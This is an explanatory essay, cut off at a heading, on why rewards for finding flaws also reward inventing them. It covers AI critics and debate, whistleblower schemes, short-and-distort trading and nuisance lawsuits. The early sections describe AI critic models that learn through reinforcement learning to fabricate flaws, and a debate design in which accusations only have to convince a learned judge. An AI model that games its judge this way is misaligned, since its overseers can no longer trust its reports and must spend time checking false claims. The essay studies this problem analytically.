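# False accusations as a way to exploit the judge: when finding flaws pays, and inventing them pays too

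## Why does a reward for finding flaws also reward inventing them?

Many institutions reward finding fault with others' work. A short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, makes money by showing that a company has misled the market. A plaintiff wins damages by proving a wrong in court. Software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of security flaws, and AI developers train critics, models that look for mistakes in other models' output. Each arrangement has three roles. The accuser earns a reward for reporting a flaw. The respondent made the work being criticized or answers for it. The judge is the person or model that decides whether to accept the accusation, which determines the reward.

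This arrangement sets people against each other because nobody else has a motive to look for flaws. The respondent knows the work best but has little to gain from advertising its faults, and the judge rarely has the time or the skill to go through all of it. In many designs each side gains by exposing the other, so both look for flaws in the other's work and take care over their own. Rewards do seem to bring out real flaws. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, cite a study of fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In industries where the law offers whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Those industries differ in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

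*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied the idea to AI, proposing debate as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

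In each of these cases the reward depends on the judge's decision, and the judge may be wrong. If the judge accepts a report of a flaw that does not exist, the accuser gets the same reward as for reporting a real one.

### Invented, unchecked and mistaken accusations

A false accusation reports a flaw that does not exist, and some accusers invent the flaw. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) deliberately generated such accusations while building a set of test problems for AI oversight. They needed an argument against each of several hundred computer programs, half of which were correct. When simpler requests failed, they asked GPT-4 to write as a possibly manipulative programmer who would argue persuasively that bug-free code has a bug.

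Other accusers don't know whether the flaw they report exists, because they haven't checked. For example, someone might forward the raw output of a scanning program to a bug bounty, or a model might write that a proof fails at the fourth step because reviews of proofs often contain such sentences.

Some accusers look carefully and still get it wrong. As a baseline for their medical questions, Recchia and colleagues measured how well a single clinician could judge 222 answers written by a model, 160 of them flawed and 62 sound. The questions were hard. The clinician caught 44% of the flawed answers and wrongly faulted about 5 of the sound ones. A trained person acting in good faith therefore had a false alarm rate (the share of sound items in which the accuser alleges a flaw) of 8%.

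An accusation can also be false when the item does have a flaw, because the accuser may name the wrong one. In the programming problems, expert annotators found problems in 323 of 648 arguments that had reached the right verdict on the code. A judge who checks only whether the verdict is right will reward those arguments along with the good ones.

### Why a model needs no intent to deceive

With AI critics, the distinction between inventing a flaw and failing to check for one is less clear. Developers often train critics by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely. If a critic earns reward whenever a judge accepts its objection, training strengthens whatever the accepted objections had in common, which may be accuracy but may also be a severe tone or a habit of citing line numbers. A critic can therefore learn to make false accusations without anyone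 planning a deception, so the term "fabricated flaw" covers both knowing false accusations and those a model produces because such claims earned reward.

Models already face a similar incentive when they answer ordinary questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make things up because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In an exam without negative marking, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, pick up the raters' preference for confident and fluent answers, so training makes models sound more confident whether or not they become more accurate. Both works are about answering questions, but the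 reasoning extends easily to critics. A critic that earns reward only for accepted flaws gets nothing for writing "I found no flaw", just as the student gets nothing for "I don't know".

Tone gives a judge little help in recognising guesses. In the tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. The models did hedge more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), so a hedge carries some information, but hedging scored only 0.56 as a way of telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The problem was clearest when questions left out something necessary. Of 471 attempted answers to these questions, only 27 mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption before answering.

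Training a critic to be right can also give different results from training it to convince a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model supplies the feedback) that trained only the critic, kept the answering model fixed, and used questions with known answers. The critic learned reasonably well when it was rewarded for reaching the correct verdict itself, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing an AI judge of the correct verdict. Both rewards depended on knowing the correct answer. Debate is meant for cases where the developer has no answer key and so can reward only what the judge believes.

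### When an accusation pays

Let $q$ be the chance that the judge accepts an accusation, $B$ the reward for acceptance, $c$ the cost of making the accusation and $F$ the penalty if the judge rejects it. The accuser pays $c$ either way, gains $B$ with probability $q$ and loses $F$ with probability $1-q$. Accusing is worthwhile on average when

$$qB > c + (1-q)F,$$

or, solved for the chance of success, when $q > (c+F)/(B+F)$. With a reward of 1,000, a cost of 10 and no penalty, a 1% chance of acceptance is enough to break even.

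Whether the flaw exists affects the inequality only through $q$ and $c$. A true accusation is usually more likely to succeed, because a judge who looks will find the flaw, and this higher $q$ raises the accuser's expected payoff. But it also usually takes more work, because somebody had to find the flaw first, and this higher $c$ lowers the payoff.

Which effect is stronger depends on the judge. Suppose a real flaw takes 400 worth of work to find, and the judge accepts a report of it nine times in ten. With $B$ at 1,000 and no penalty, the expected profit is 900 − 400 = 500. An invented flaw takes 10 worth of work. If the judge accepts it six times in ten, the expected profit is 600 − 10 = 590, so inventing is more profitable than searching. If the judge accepts it only twice in ten, the expected profit is 190. That is less per accusation than searching yields, but it is still a profit, and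 the accuser can invent many flaws in the time one search takes. In general, an invented accusation is more profitable than a real one when the work it saves exceeds $B + F$ times the difference between their chances of acceptance.

Buccirossi and colleagues derive a rule of the same form for whistleblowers. In their model, an employee who knows the firm is innocent still files a claim if the chance of a wrongful conviction times the reward is greater than the chance of an acquittal times the sanction for false reporting, plus the cost of the employer's retaliation. The same condition applies to an employee who knows the firm is guilty, but with the chance of a rightful conviction. If courts convict one innocent firm in ten and there is no retaliation, accusing an innocent firm pays whenever the sanction is less than a ninth of the reward.

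The rule gives the conditions under which false accusations are profitable, but people may not make them even then. Buccirossi and colleagues point out that false reports have not been a major problem in several American reward programmes. Most whistleblower schemes take information under penalty of perjury, which raises $F$. In the financial regulators' programmes, a tip earns nothing unless it leads to sanctions above a million dollars, which lowers $q$ for a weak claim. People also have scruples and reputations, which the inequality leaves out. A critic in training has neither, unless its developers add something to the reward that has the same effect.

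An accuser can also profit without a judge believing the accusation. The respondent may pay to end the matter. If fighting a claim would cost an innocent company 50, settling for 30 leaves it better off, and the accuser profits even though the judge would very probably have rejected the claim. Other people may also act on the accusation before anyone rules on it. If investors sell the shares or customers leave, a short seller can close the bet at a profit before the company replies. The relevant $q$ is then the chance that enough people believe the charge for a few hours or days, and an accurate ruling later does not reduce it.

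### What rare flaws do to precision

Even an honest accuser will make mostly false accusations if real flaws are rare enough. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are flawed, a base rate of 2%. The accuser reports 90% of the real flaws (the recall) and also alleges flaws in 10% of the 980 sound items. That gives 18 true accusations and 98 false ones, so the precision, the share of accusations that are true, is 18 out of 116, or about 16%.

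| Recall | False alarm rate | True accusations | False accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 100% | 10% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| 90% | 1% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| 100% | 100% (accuses everything) | 20 | 980 | 2% |

Raising recall to 100% barely changes the precision, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% quadruples it. Precision is $rb / (rb + a(1-b))$, where $b$ is the base rate, $r$ is the recall and $a$ is the false alarm rate. When $b$ is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless $a$ is also small.

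In the test, 72% of the answers were flawed, and about 93% of the clinician's objections fell on flawed answers. If only 2% of the answers had been flawed, the same recall and false alarm rate would have produced about 9 true accusations for every 79 false ones, a precision of 10%. A critic's precision on a test set full of errors is therefore a poor guide to its precision on work that is mostly sound.

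Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the same problem for software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. For two thirds of the alarms to be genuine, a detector that catches every attack can raise an alarm on only about 1 in 100,000 innocent records. If it catches only 70% of attacks, 58% of its alarms are still genuine. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are genuine even when the detector catches every attack, with roughly a hundred false alarms a day for two real ones. The frequencies are Axelsson's assumptions, but a site with different numbers would still face the same basic problem.

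Unlike a log monitor, which has a fixed false alarm rate, an accuser seeking a reward can choose its rate. If rejected accusations carry no penalty, a high rate earns the most reward. The last row of the table shows the end result, in which the accuser flags everything, precision falls to the base rate, and the judge learns nothing from the accusations.

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, found signs of a drift in that direction among American banks. Regulators fined banks for failing to report suspicious transfers (AmSouth Bank paid 50 million dollars, Riggs Bank 25 million) but not for reporting lawful ones. In the accuser's rule, $B$ was the fine a bank escaped and $F$ was zero. As the fines grew, banks filed more reports, including one that wrongly identified Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader, as suspicious. Meanwhile, money-laundering prosecutions fell, although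 estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. Takáts argues that prosecutions fell because each extra report makes the others less informative, until a bank that reports every transaction gives no information about which ones are suspicious. Prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, and he says only that the figures are consistent with his model.

### The price of checking

A precision of 16% would be tolerable if checking took no time. But the clinicians who worked for Recchia and colleagues, who could look things up online, reported a median of 29 minutes per question. At that pace, checking the 116 accusations in the first row of the table takes 56 hours, including 47 spent on flaws that do not exist. This still saves time for a judge who has 56 hours, since checking all 1,000 items directly would take more than 480. But a judge who has only ten hours can check about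 20 accusations, and if those are picked at random, on average 3 will be real. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the judge would find 13 real flaws in the same ten hours.

Making an accusation takes much less work than judging one. A language model can write an objection in seconds, but a person needs as long as before to resolve it. Irving and colleagues give an example of this gap, though they use it to make another point. Two agents are debating a proof thousands of pages long, and one of them claims, in a single sentence, that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other agent's reply appeals to a theorem and a definition that the human judge has never seen, and the two agents then have to keep debating until they have reduced the dispute to one inference simple enough for the judge to check.

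This can be consistent with the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because that assumption concerns who wins when both sides play well. A false charge may be certain to lose in the end and still take far more work to expose than to make. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as an empirical question for each setting. They also expect human time to be too scarce for every debate, so they suggest training a model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. This reduces the human effort needed, but it also means that in most debates an accusation only has to convince the predictor.

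A judge who cannot keep up with false accusations may start ignoring all accusations. Axelsson guessed that a stream of false alarms would teach the one security officer on site to ignore every alarm, even on days when there was time to look into each. He had no experiments from computer security and relied on studies of operators in power stations and other plants. Later, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarised studies in which frequent false alarms lowered operators' trust, slowed their reactions and made them respond less often. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected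 deaths. The comparison is statistical, and it concerns the public's response to honest errors, since weather forecasters gain nothing from false warnings. There is no obvious reason why people would be more patient with accusers who profit from false accusations.

Ignoring accusations doesn't solve the problem, however. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for security staff: acting on every alarm is expensive because most are false, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. The problem is worse when accusers respond to rewards, because a judge who stops reading closely changes who bothers to accuse. In the earlier example, the real flaw took 400 to find and the invented one took 10. If a tired judge accepts three accusations in ten more or less at random, each report earns 300 on average. The honest accuser then loses 100 per report and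 gives up, while the inventor still makes 290. Precision falls further as a result, which gives the judge even less reason to read closely.

False reports also change how the accused behave. In the model of Buccirossi and colleagues, suppose that courts acquit one in ten guilty firms and convict one in ten innocent ones, and that the fine for fraud is 100. If employees report only guilty firms, fraud is profitable for a firm that would gain more than 90 from it. If employees report every firm, the threshold drops to 80, because honest firms are now sometimes fined too and honesty protects them less. If employees stop reporting, as they will once no report succeeds, every firm in the model commits fraud.

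## Can short sellers profit from false reports about companies?

When a short seller accuses a company, the investors who trade in the first hours and days are the judge, because they set the price at which the short seller can close the position.

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and later buys them back to return to the lender, keeping the difference if the price has dropped and paying it if the price has risen. Another way to bet on a fall is to buy a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. A put gains value as the share falls, and its buyer can lose only what it cost. A call option is the right to buy at a fixed price, and it gains value as the share rises. Options cost a fraction of the share price, so a small stake can multiply within days if the price moves the right way.

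### How the trade works

"Short and distort" means betting against a company and then publishing false or misleading claims about it. Suppose the shares trade at $50. On Monday the accuser borrows 10,000 shares and sells them for $500,000. The accuser also spends $10,000 on puts, which give the right to sell another 10,000 shares at $50 until Friday. On Tuesday the accuser publishes an article alleging that the company bribes its customers, and the price drops to $45. That afternoon the accuser buys back the shares for $450,000 and sells the puts for about $50,000. The profit is $50,000 on the shares and about $40,000 on the puts, before fees.

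On Thursday the company shows that the bribery never happened, and the price returns to $50. This costs the accuser nothing, because the bet is already closed. The shareholders who sold at $45 lose money. An accuser who expects the correction can also buy shares or call options while the stock is at $45 and profit again when the price recovers.

A true report can cause the same initial price drop as a false one. After a true report, though, the price stays down or keeps falling, and a short seller who waits earns more. Someone who believes the report therefore has a reason to hold on. But holding a short position is risky, and honest short sellers often leave early too, so a quick exit doesn't show that a seller lied. Muddy Waters, a well-known short-selling firm, warns readers that it aims to start closing most or all of its position as soon as a report is out, according to Institutional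 Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* (2026).

### Mitts's study of pseudonymous attacks

In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) looked for signs of such campaigns on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish analyses of companies, often under pen names. Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, collected all 14,730 articles from 2010 to 2017 that recommended betting against a share. He dropped any article that appeared within a week of another about the same company. He also dropped companies worth less than $2 billion, because their prices react slowly and swing a lot anyway. He counted an author as pseudonymous only if three hired workers all agreed that the author's profile pointed to no identifiable person.

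Pseudonymous authors tend to pick slightly smaller and less profitable companies, which could by itself make prices behave differently. Mitts therefore matched their articles with real-name articles that were similar in company size, profit, debt, volatility, industry, and year and hour of publication, among other things. This left 2,900 articles, 1,720 of them pseudonymous.

Around publication, prices in both groups fell by about 1% more than general market movements would predict. They did not tend to recover after real-name articles. After pseudonymous ones, the average loss shrank by almost a third, from 1.06% on the second trading day to 0.73% on the fifth. Steeper falls led to bigger rebounds. Mitts estimates the total mispricing around the 1,720 attacks at more than $20.1 billion, or roughly $12 million per article.

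Options trading also looked suspicious. Relative to real-name articles, the number of outstanding puts rose by about 8% compared with calls in the figures for publication day. Those figures run a day late, so the buying happened the day before, when only the author, anyone the author had told and possibly the website's editors (who are banned from trading on that knowledge) knew an article was coming. Between the second and fifth day, calls gained on puts by a similar amount, as they would if someone expected the price to recover. Mitts could not see who made the trades.

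### Changing names to escape a bad record

Reputation ought to stop this. An author whose attacks keep proving wrong should lose readers, and with them the power to move prices. Mitts explains why that may fail with a model by the economists Bénabou and Laroque, in which investors don't know whether an author is honest or an opportunist. Let $h$ be the probability they give to honesty, $s$ the chance that an honest author's prediction comes true, and $t$ the chance that an opportunist reports sincerely. The chance that the author's next prediction comes true is then

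$$\pi = hs + (1-h)\,[\,st + (1-s)(1-t)\,].$$

After a failed prediction, investors lower their belief in the author's honesty to $(1-s)h/(1-\pi)$. If honest authors are never wrong ($s=1$), this is zero, and one failure ends the author's influence. But honest authors do make mistakes. Suppose they are right 80% of the time, an opportunist is sincere half the time, and investors start at $h = 0.5$. One failure lowers $h$ to about 0.29, and a second lowers it to about 0.14. The opportunist loses influence gradually and may profit from several attacks under one name. An author using a pen name can then abandon it and start again at 0.5 with a new account.

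Investors could refuse to believe any pseudonymous author, but they would then ignore people with good reasons to hide their names. Some have employers who forbid them to publish, and others fear that a company will sue them over a true report. Such a lawsuit is expensive to defend against, even for an author who wins. Mitts also found that trading on pseudonymous attacks was profitable on average, despite the rebounds, so investors weren't foolish to listen. They listened to newcomers too, and 182 articles by first-time authors coincided with share price falls of more than 3%.

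Several of Mitts's results fit the model. The rebounds and the unusual options trading were concentrated among authors with no record or a good one. An author's last article was more likely to be pseudonymous, especially when the market had barely reacted to it. Evidence that the same people came back under other names is much weaker. Mitts compared writing styles and found that pseudonymous authors' style grew closer to that of departed authors as they published more articles, which could mean that returning authors disguise their style at first. He warns that the sample is small and the result may be due to chance. Authors who stopped writing after being ignored may also have given up rather than changed names.

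### What a rebound can prove

Mitts did not check whether the articles were true. He says he studies short sellers' analysis, as distinct from factually false articles, and he infers deception from movements in stock prices and options trading. A rebound shows that investors who sold in the first days pushed the price lower than later investors thought justified. Those early sellers may have believed a lie, overreacted to an accurate article, or followed an author who made an honest mistake. Mitts replies that honest mistakes would not explain why someone bought puts the day before publication. That is a reasonable point, but short sellers who believe their own reports also bet before publishing them.

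He also says, correctly, that manipulation requires mispricing, but a test for a rebound within five days misses mispricing that lasts longer. If nobody refutes a false accusation for a month, the price stays low all month, and the study would count the accusation among the attacks without a rebound. Counting rebounds can therefore understate the number of false reports as well as overstate it. Partial rebounds are even harder to interpret, because an article can combine accurate findings with an exaggerated conclusion.

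Most of the articles may not have been accusations in the usual sense. Mitts found that pseudonymous authors used words related to fraud, accounting restatements and legal trouble no more often than real-name authors did. He takes this as a sign that lurid content did not cause the rebounds. It also means the study provides little evidence about fraud allegations in particular, where a false charge would do the most harm.

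### The dispute over the data

Carson Block, who runs Muddy Waters, criticized the study in *Distorting the Shorts* (2022), a paper submitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. Seeking Alpha generally requires writers to state whether they hold a position, and Block found that only 359 of the 1,720 pseudonymous articles in Mitts's own spreadsheet, or 21%, disclosed a short one. Even if every article with missing information came from a short seller, the share would be 41%. Block also looked up nine of the writers and found mostly ordinary investment commentary. One had called the restaurant chain Chipotle a wonderful company with overpriced shares.

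In a New York Times article that Block quotes, Mitts answered that some of the authors could be lying about their positions. Block points out that prices did not rebound after articles by the disclosed short sellers. But this doesn't rule out manipulation, because someone planning it would be the least likely to disclose a position.

His point about timing is stronger. Of the articles without a disclosed short position, 402 appeared within ten days of the company's earnings announcement, when prices and options trading are volatile anyway. These articles show the fall and rebound. The other 959 show no build-up of puts beforehand and an average fall of only 0.27%, which was not statistically significant. If undisclosed short sellers were manipulating prices throughout the year, some trace should appear in this larger group. But earnings dates can explain the contrast with real-name articles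 only if they affected pseudonymous articles more. Mitts did not match articles on earnings dates, and repeating the matching with those dates included would test this.

Block found no rebound when he lowered the minimum company value from $2 billion to $1.5 billion, $1 billion or $500 million, or removed it. He suspects that Mitts chose $2 billion to get the result. But Block also reports that the rebound generally gets sharper as the minimum rises above $2 billion, which would be unexpected if the result came from a lucky cutoff. Either way, the finding doesn't apply to smaller companies, which are the usual targets. Only about a quarter of the activist campaigns in a commercial database that Block consulted concerned companies worth at least $2 billion.

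Block also divides the $20.1 billion by the combined value of the companies, $88.7 trillion, and gets 0.02%. This percentage somewhat understates the effect, because the combined value counts a company again for each article about it, and Apple alone was the subject of 35. Still, an average of $12 million is small for companies of this size, and the $20.1 billion total makes the effect sound larger than it was.

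Mitts and Block also disagree about the study's one detailed example. In November 2016 an author called SkyTides published an article about Insulet, a maker of insulin pumps. The shares fell from $35.21 to $32.77 in three trading days and were back at $35.12 two trading days later. Mitts found a large purchase of puts the day before the article and presented the case as likely manipulation. Block replies that SkyTides had published a first article two weeks earlier, on a day when the shares rose 5.6%. Shares of ten comparable companies also fell by about 5% on average over the same days, though they recovered less of the loss. SkyTides gave Block a tax form showing 14 put contracts on Insulet and a profit of about $1,370, and said the trades came before the first article. If the form is complete, someone else bought the puts that Mitts noticed, and the example does not support his account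 of the author.

Both men have money at stake. Block lists several clients of Mitts's consulting firm who had been in conflict with short sellers, including the property company Farmland Partners and the litigation funder Burford Capital. In the study, Mitts discloses that he consults on short-and-distort matters and states that he has no financial interest in the cases he studied. Block earns his living by short selling, and his firm published a critical report on Burford in 2019. When Burford sought trading data in a London court, the judge called Mitts's analysis "fundamentally flawed", but that analysis concerned a different kind of manipulation and used different data from the study.

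The study gives reasonable grounds for thinking that investors overreact a little to pseudonymous articles about large companies. Its case that the writers cause the overreaction deliberately is weaker. The earnings problem is also serious enough that the $20.1 billion should not be quoted as the cost of lies.

### What accurate short sellers contribute

Rules that discouraged all negative reports would also silence people who are right. In Mitts's data, about two thirds of the average fall in share price after a pseudonymous attack remained on the fifth day. He cites several studies in which legal limits on short selling made prices less accurate, and another in which heavy short selling on one day predicted bad news about the company on the next. Both findings suggest short sellers often know something the price does not yet reflect.

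Activist short sellers, who publish their research after betting on it, seem to have more effect than the typical Seeking Alpha author. Block cites a study by Ljungqvist and Qian in which shares fell by an average of 7.5% on the day of an activist's first report and 3.1% on the day of a follow-up. A large fall shows that investors took the report seriously, but later events are better evidence of whether it was right. *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*, a commentary by the law firm Fenwick, notes that regulators later pursued some of Left's targets for fraudulent practices. These findings are encouraging, but they don't show what share of short sellers' accusations are true. Measuring that would require checking each claim in a full set of reports, including the forgotten ones, against what later came out.

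### Why courts rarely punish a false report

A company that wants to sue over a report must first find a false statement of fact in it, and careful authors make few of these. SkyTides wrote that it had obtained "evidence" of a payoff to a whistleblower at Insulet. The evidence was that a court had sealed some documents in a former employee's lawsuit, from which the author inferred a settlement. The article also said that the chief executive had "allegedly" told staff to bribe doctors. As Mitts points out, it can be true that someone made an allegation even if the allegation is false. Readers may still sell their shares because they think the bribery happened.

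Opinions are even harder to challenge in court. Someone who writes "This share is worth half its price" may be wrong without having lied. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can count as a misstatement when its author does not sincerely hold it, so a plaintiff has to show what the author believed at the time. American law has also long protected anonymous speech, although the leading cases concern politics and do not rule out securities fraud claims.

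Prosecutors and regulators can instead accuse the author of manipulating the price, but they too must prove intent. A federal appeals court held in *ATSI* that short selling, even on a large scale, is not manipulative unless the seller does something more to create a false impression of how investors value the share. A lower court went further in *SEC v. Masri* and accepted that ordinary trades can be manipulative if their only purpose is to move the price. Not all other courts have followed *Masri*. Mitts imagines a case in which the SEC has identified the author and can show that the same person bought puts before the article and calls after it. The author could still say that the shares were overpriced before the article and underpriced after the panic. If the author is pseudonymous, investigators must first obtain account records and trace internet addresses, and Mitts expects them to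 spend their limited time on easier cases.

This makes the expected penalty in the accuser's rule small. Even a heavy fine does little to deter an author with a one-in-a-hundred chance of paying it.

### The conviction of Andrew Left

The most important recent case is that of Andrew Left, who published research on companies as Citron Research and often appeared on business television. On June 1, 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted him of running a securities fraud scheme and of 12 further counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four. The case did not depend on proving a report false. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California puts his profits between 2018 and 2023 at $21 million or more (*Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*).

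According to prosecutors, Andrew Left took a position, published a dramatic claim with a target price, and closed the position within hours, often at a price far from the target. Some of his options expired on the day he published. He had placed orders in advance to close his positions automatically once the price moved far enough. After calling one company a fraud on television, he said he had closed only a small part of his position, but he had closed most of it that day. In another instance, described in Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*, he called the streaming company Roku "uninvestible" and suggested he wasn't trading it. The government said he made $700,000 from shorting it that same day.

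The same method works with praise. In November 2018 Left announced that Citron was buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, which were then trading at about $144, and predicted they would reach $165. In under two hours, he sold everything he had bought before the announcement, at around $150, for a profit of at least $960,000. The next day the price was back at $144.

Left maintains that he made no false statements, as The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud* reports. The head of a cannabis company testified that Left had published an inaccurate report that quickly drove down its share price, according to Law360's *USA v. Left*. But the deception in the case concerned what Left told readers about his own bets. Fenwick describes the verdict as the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller to focus on trading and positions instead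 of the truth of the research.

Much of the argument at trial concerned Left's disclaimer, which said he might trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that he should have said he would. The judge's instructions let the jury consider whether this omission made his statements half-truths, an idea from *Omnicare*. Block, who is not a neutral observer either, told Institutional Investor that the rule was meant for companies selling shares to the public and gives Left good grounds for appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over 'Unusual' Courtroom Error* (2026) reported that Left also asked for a mistrial because the jurors had filled in an outdated verdict form that included a charge no longer in the case. In late August he was awaiting sentencing on August 31 and planned to appeal afterwards.

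Short sellers had begun to adapt soon after his indictment in 2024. Muddy Waters added the words "possibly all" to its warning about how much of a position it would close. Kerrisdale Capital, another short-selling firm, told readers to assume that it had shorted heavily just before publishing and would buy back heavily just after. Such warnings are easy to add, and they address the half-truth that prosecutors relied on. But they do not make a report more accurate, and an author who invents a flaw can print the same warning and still profit when the price first falls. Some investors are waiting for the outcome of the appeal before deciding whether to keep funding activist short sellers, including those whose reports are true.

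## Why do baseless lawsuits earn settlements?

A lawsuit can pay even if the judge would reject it, because fighting a claim can cost the defendant more than settling it. Suppose filing a claim costs the plaintiff $1,000, and getting it dismissed would cost the defendant $10,000 in lawyers' fees. Even if both sides know the claim is baseless, any settlement between those two sums leaves the defendant better off than fighting and the plaintiff better off than not suing. This works because each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins.

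But the plaintiff's threat seems empty. If the defendant refuses to pay, the plaintiff would do better to drop the case than to go through an expensive trial and almost certainly lose. A defendant who knows this seems to have no reason to pay. Since the 1980s, legal scholars have offered several explanations, which imply different remedies.

### Who has to spend money first

*A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) explains these settlements by the order in which the two sides spend money. The plaintiff pays a small sum to file. The defendant then has to respond or will normally lose by default. The plaintiff doesn't have to decide whether to pay for a trial until the defendant has paid for a defense.

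In their example, filing costs $25, the defense costs $200 and the plaintiff's side of a trial costs $100. The claim is for $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, so a trial would bring in $10 on average and the plaintiff would never go through with it. The plaintiff files anyway and demands $180 to settle. The defendant pays, because ignoring the suit would cost $1,000 and defending against it would cost $200, even though the plaintiff would then drop it. The plaintiff doesn't need a credible threat of trial, because filing is enough to force the defendant to spend money.

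The same reasoning applies to sound claims that are too small to be worth taking to trial. If a plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning $300 and a trial would cost $250, going to trial loses money on average. This plaintiff can also settle for up to $200, the cost of the defense. A sound claim and a baseless one can therefore settle for the same amount, so it is hard to count baseless suits by looking for small settlements.

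Bone, in *Modeling Frivolous Suits*, doubts that this explains large payments. A defendant who knows the facts can file a simple denial, and the plaintiff must then spend money or lose the case. If the denial costs $1,000 instead of $10,000, the plaintiff in the opening example has nothing to gain. Rosenberg and Shavell are less optimistic. They note that a skilled plaintiff can word a complaint to survive a motion to dismiss, and the defendant then has to gather evidence to end the case before trial, usually at considerable expense.

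A company that expects many such suits can also refuse to settle the first few and earn a reputation for fighting. Fighting costs less per suit if the suits are related. Rosenberg and Shavell imagine 1,000 suits that share $20,000 of evidence and need another $50 of work each. The average defense then costs $70, and a plaintiff who would have to pay more than that to file won't sue. Bone adds that plaintiffs' lawyers have good reason to learn which defendants fight. But he thinks the strategy is useless against plaintiffs who can sue at almost no cost, such as prisoners who file without a lawyer.

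### When the defendant cannot tell which claims are real

So far the defendant has known that the claim is baseless. *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (Bebchuk, 1987) considers a defendant who doesn't know how much a trial is worth to the plaintiff, who may, for example, know more about the injury. If the defendant refuses to pay, plaintiffs who are bluffing will drop their suits, but the rest will go to trial. An offer can therefore be worthwhile even though the bluffers will accept it too.

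In Bebchuk's model the defendant raises the offer until an extra dollar costs as much as it saves. Let $F(S)$ be the share of plaintiffs who would accept an offer $S$, $f(S)$ the density of plaintiffs for whom $S$ is just enough, and $C_p$ and $C_d$ the trial costs of the plaintiff and the defendant. The extra dollar goes to everyone who would have accepted anyway, but it avoids trials against plaintiffs who were close to accepting. The best offer, if it is worth making one at all, satisfies

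$$F(S) = (C_p + C_d)\,f(S).$$

Suppose a trial costs each side $10,000, and what a plaintiff would gain on average after paying that cost is equally likely to be anything from -$5,000 to $30,000. The defendant's best offer is then $15,000. The one plaintiff in seven who would lose money at trial accepts it, and so do half of the others. Without these bluffers, the defendant would offer $20,000, and only a third of the remaining plaintiffs would go to trial. The bluffers therefore reduce the offer to other plaintiffs and cause more of them to go to trial.

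Bebchuk assumes that suing costs nothing, so everybody sues. In *The effect of frivolous lawsuits on the settlement of litigation*, Katz (1990) lets people with baseless claims decide whether to file. Bone illustrates Katz's model with John, who trips over his own shoelaces in a grocery store and considers claiming that he slipped on a puddle. Mary, the owner, can't tell whether he is lying. Genuine plaintiffs win 80% of such trials and receive $50,000 when they win, and a trial costs each side $10,000. On average, taking a genuine claim to trial earns the plaintiff $30,000 and costs Mary $50,000.

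If Mary offers everyone $30,000, she saves $20,000 on each genuine claim and wastes $30,000 on each baseless one. This is worthwhile as long as fewer than 40% of claims are baseless. So if fewer than 40% of potential plaintiffs are like John, she settles with everybody, and everyone like John sues.

If half of the potential plaintiffs are like John, paying everyone becomes too expensive. But Mary can't refuse to pay anyone either, because the Johns would stop suing and she would then be better off settling the genuine claims. In the model's equilibrium, two thirds of the Johns sue, which keeps baseless claims at 40% of the total, and Mary settles only about 3% of all cases. Since filing costs $1,000, a one-in-thirty chance of a $30,000 settlement lets John break even. About 97% of the genuine plaintiffs have to go to trial. Bone considers this harm to genuine claims a more serious problem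 than the cost of litigating baseless ones.

Surprisingly, Katz finds that higher filing costs don't deter these suits. If filing cost $3,000, Mary could settle up to one case in 10 without making baseless suits profitable, and two thirds of the Johns would still sue. If filing cost $100, she could settle no more than one in 300. Cheap filing would therefore hurt genuine plaintiffs even if the number of baseless suits stayed the same. The model leaves out much of real bargaining, since Mary makes a single offer and learns nothing about John's fall before trial.

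### Costs that arrive in stages

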